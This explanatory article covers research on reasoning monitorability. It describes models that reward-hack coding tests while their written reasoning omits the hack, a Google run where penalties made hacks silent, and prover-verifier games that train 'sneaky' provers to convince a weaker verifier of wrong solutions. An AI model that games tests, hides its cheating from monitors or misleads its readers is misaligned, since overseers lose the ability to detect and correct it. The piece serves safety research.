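### How the penalty could cause this

The stated reward did not favour one kind of reasoning over another, apart from a small reward for putting it between the right tags. The KL penalty implicitly rewards reasoning that resembles the reference's, because it applies to every token of the reasoning. The reference rarely writes about cheating the tests, so a policy that often does loses reward on those tokens.

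Suppose that describing a hack adds 20 nats of divergence, which makes the penalty 0.4 at β = 0.02. In these experiments, a successful hack earned 4 points. If the model has to write the description to work out the hack, omitting it avoids the 0.4 penalty but forfeits the 4 points. If the model can produce the hack anyway, omitting the description raises its net reward by 0.4. DAPO rescales rewards within each group of responses, so the actual size of the penalty relative to the reward would differ, but omitting the description would still increase the net reward only in the second case.

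Golechha and colleagues use this reasoning to predict what should happen in training environments that contain a hack:

| Can the model hack without writing about it? | KL penalty on reasoning? | Expected reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Describes the hack |
| Yes | Yes | Resembles the reference and leaves out the hack |
| Yes | No | Describes the hack by default, but may drift |

The Olmo results fit the last two rows. Qwen's 70% without a penalty shows that the default can't be taken for granted.

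They also measured where the KL divergence occurred. In runs with unfaithful reasoning, the policy's reasoning had diverged much less from the reference than in runs where they rewarded faithfulness. This is consistent with the penalty suppressing descriptions of the hack, but it is weak evidence that the penalty was the cause, because reasoning that never mentions a hack will be closer to the reference whatever the reason for the omission.

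Memorisation is another possible cause. The same three hacks worked on every problem, so a model could learn to produce them without reasoning. Golechha and colleagues doubt that this is the main explanation, because Olmo faced the same hacks without the penalty and still described them. Memorisation may still make it possible for the penalty to remove the description, because the model no longer needs it to produce the hack.

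The penalty was weak, making up only about 2% to 3% of the total loss. It may have been even weaker on words that the reference rarely uses, if the runs used GRPO's usual k3 estimator in the loss. The effect still appeared in every seed, which suggests that reasoning with no influence on the reward is easy to change.

### Two attempts to fix it

In one variation, Golechha and colleagues applied the KL penalty only to the code, not to the reasoning. This roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning, to about 50%. The proposed mechanism explains this drop but not the unfaithful reasoning that remained, since the penalty no longer acted on the reasoning directly. The penalty may still have affected the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the code.

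The other variation kept the full penalty and deducted 0.5 points when the judge found the reasoning unfaithful. The reasoning became almost completely faithful, but the model continued to hack. At β = 0.02, a 0.5-point deduction equals the penalty for 25 nats of divergence, so in the 20-nat example it would be just large enough to make describing the hack worthwhile.

That result is harder to interpret because the model's training and evaluation used the same kind of judge. A model could learn to write whatever satisfies that judge, even if other readers wouldn't understand it. Golechha and colleagues raise this concern themselves and don't know how likely it is.

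On separate tests of misaligned behaviour, models that hacked and said so in their reasoning had a misalignment rate about three times as high as models that hacked silently. This held for models trained without a KL penalty and for those trained with the penalty and a reward for faithfulness. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons explicitly about cheating may learn a general willingness to misbehave, while one that hacks silently may only memorise a few tricks.

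If that is right, a developer who removes the KL penalty could make hacking easier to catch but more harmful when nobody catches it. The obvious solution is to remove opportunities to hack from the training environment, since all of these models learned to cheat because training rewarded it.

### Whether this happens in large training runs

Three conditions have to hold: the environment contains a hack, the model can carry it out without reasoning about it in writing, and something in training favours reasoning that doesn't mention it. Golechha and colleagues tested the second condition on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, using several sets of tasks with known exploits. Without written reasoning, the models could almost always find the exploits. The tests measured only this ability, because safety training would normally stop the models from using the exploits.

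That ability is likely to grow. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that base models that are better at predicting text can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some architectural changes also increase this unwritten reasoning. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. Neither measure perfectly predicts how easily a monitor can catch misbehaviour, but OpenAI concludes from them that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Similarly, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models before release that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than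 the institute expected.

The third condition is the hardest to check because few commercial developers disclose whether they use a KL penalty. Golechha and colleagues also note that the hacks in their experiments were simple and worked on every problem, whereas a hack that varies between problems might require written reasoning. They call the work preliminary and want it repeated with larger models and more realistic environments.

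Even if the effect turns out to be uncommon, developers who say they don't train on a model's reasoning should also disclose any indirect pressure on it, as Golechha and colleagues recommend. These developers mean that no reward depends directly on the reasoning. But a KL penalty over the whole response does act on it, and so can other common techniques, such as penalties on length or training a model to match a teacher's probabilities for each token.

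### Google's accidental penalty

In a small Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning, putting direct but unintended pressure on it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses the run, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run did not contribute to any released model.

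During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Most of the added silent hacks would therefore have been extra hacks rather than replacements for open ones. A developer who counted only the suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

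In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the frequency of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. The penalty on the reasoning therefore probably caused the decline in the first run, although two runs are too few to show how large the effect would usually be.

The two cases share a mechanism, although one penalty targeted cheating and the other only distance from a reference. Golechha and colleagues connect them using a Google DeepMind framework that divides the total reward into one part that depends on the output and another that depends on the reasoning. The two parts conflict when reasoning that describes how to earn the output reward scores poorly. With an exploitable test, the output reward favours hacking, but Google's penalty and the KL penalty both favoured reasoning that didn't mention it. The deduction for unfaithfulness did not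 conflict with the output reward because it favoured reasoning that matched the code.

### A weaker model as the reader

Another approach is to reward reasoning that a weaker reader can check. In tandem training, the reader is a junior model that stays frozen throughout. Kirchner and colleagues adapted another method, prover-verifier games, for large language models. These games freeze the reader for one round at a time, then train a new one to reject misleading reasoning that the previous one accepted.

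The strong model, or prover, writes a solution to a problem. The weaker verifier reads it and scores how likely it is to be correct. In most runs, the verifier had used a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round works as follows:

1. Train a verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Its examples come from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. Freeze the verifier and train a prover against it. For each problem, a random instruction asks the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful role earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do.
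3. Add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's examples, return both models to their starting weights and begin again.

Each round restarts from the initial weights, so only the verifier's training examples carry over. Including earlier provers' solutions in those examples should stop a new verifier from accepting wrong answers that rely on old tricks, much as training against past opponents keeps a game-playing agent from forgetting how to beat them.

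The game is designed to achieve completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that no prover of the same type can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the game reaches a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function, so it explains the design but doesn't guarantee the same result for real networks.

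In practice, the reward puts convincing the verifier ahead of being correct. The trainer first subtracts the average score for that problem from each solution's score. Suppose four solutions have relative scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2:

| Solution | Relative score | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Incorrect | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
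| Incorrect | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gets no more reward for a correct solution that the verifier rates as unconvincing than for a wrong one. This trains the prover to write solutions the verifier can follow, but it can also discourage correct solutions that the verifier can't follow.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward for the helpful role that ranked every correct solution above every incorrect one. It worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles developed different writing styles, so the verifier could recognise the style without learning to check the mathematics.

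### What happened when people checked the solutions

In the main human test, 75 people made nearly 16,000 judgements, again with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, they could judge these solutions as well as those of the starting model, even though the trained prover solved many more problems. Nobody had trained the verifier to imitate human readers, so this is good evidence that solutions a weak model can check are also easier for people to check, at least in school mathematics.

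The prover was about 60% accurate, compared with about 80% for one trained only for correct answers, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). OpenAI says the prover improved half as much as the one trained only for correctness, which implies a starting accuracy of about 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax.

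The true legibility tax may be smaller. The same weights played both the helpful and sneaky roles, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the sneaky role interfered. The model also had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. Finally, the baseline was the model at the end of correctness-only training. An earlier checkpoint would have been easier to read but less accurate, although Kirchner and colleagues know of no principled way to choose one.

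The same training also produces the sneaky prover, which is less welcome. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound with a single subtle flaw. In a pilot study, ten people became less accurate at judging these solutions over the rounds. The pilot is weak evidence because everyone saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice could have affected the result. But a model trained to fool a reader that resembles people in some ways may well get better at fooling people too.

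### Choosing the reader

Results were similar when the verifier's training compute was between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's, but at a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier too small to follow the mathematics can only reward text that looks like mathematics. In one example, the solution to a question about the age of Shawna's father contained several sentences about introducing "useful notations" and gave an answer of 385 dollars.

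A verifier as large as the prover also failed. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. They had not tuned the settings for each size, so poor settings may partly explain the failure.

Retraining did make the mid-sized verifiers more robust. The researchers tested this by training new provers only to be sneaky. After the first round, none of these provers learned within 8,000 training steps to fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth could still be fooled until the fourth round. As with the defended Go programs, other attacks might still work.

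A more robust verifier may not by itself make solutions easier to read. In another version, the prover had no roles and maximised the verifier's score, while the verifier learned from the resulting mistakes. The verifier became harder to exploit by some measures, but people in the pilot study became no better at judging the prover's solutions.

The method also needs problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues tested it only on school mathematics, where most solutions follow a standard pattern. They leave open whether a prover trained this way would stay readable on problems that nobody can grade.

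### Freezing the solver and training a translator

Kim and Lee avoid losing accuracy for the sake of clarity by using one model to solve problems and another to explain the solutions. They first train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a weaker verifier can check. The translator has to keep the solver's final answer, so the rewriting can't make it less accurate.

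The rest resembles the original game. A sneaky translator tries to write convincing arguments for wrong answers, and it sees the correct answer so it can avoid it. When the solver is wrong, the honest translator loses reward for scoring above average with the verifier, which discourages it from making a wrong answer persuasive.

The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7B, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the verifier. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the results were:

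| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tiny loss of accuracy is expected from this design. The gap between this design and the ordinary game is less informative, because the ordinary game's prover had no space to work out the problem before writing its final explanation. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have been another main cause of the prover's low score.

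Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check, which is the more important question. They report that the translator's writing became shorter and more structured over two rounds, and that the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that people would benefit too, but those results came from different models and from a prover that explained its own solutions.

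A translation also can't make the solver's reasoning faithful. Kim and Lee call a translator faithful when its final answer matches the solver's, but a matching answer doesn't show how the solver reached it. In mathematics this may not matter, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who found it. In Golechha and colleagues' coding tasks, the grader would count a successful hack as correct, so a translator would earn reward for presenting it convincingly. A monitor looking for cheating would still need the solver's own reasoning, which would reveal the hack only if the solver had written it down.
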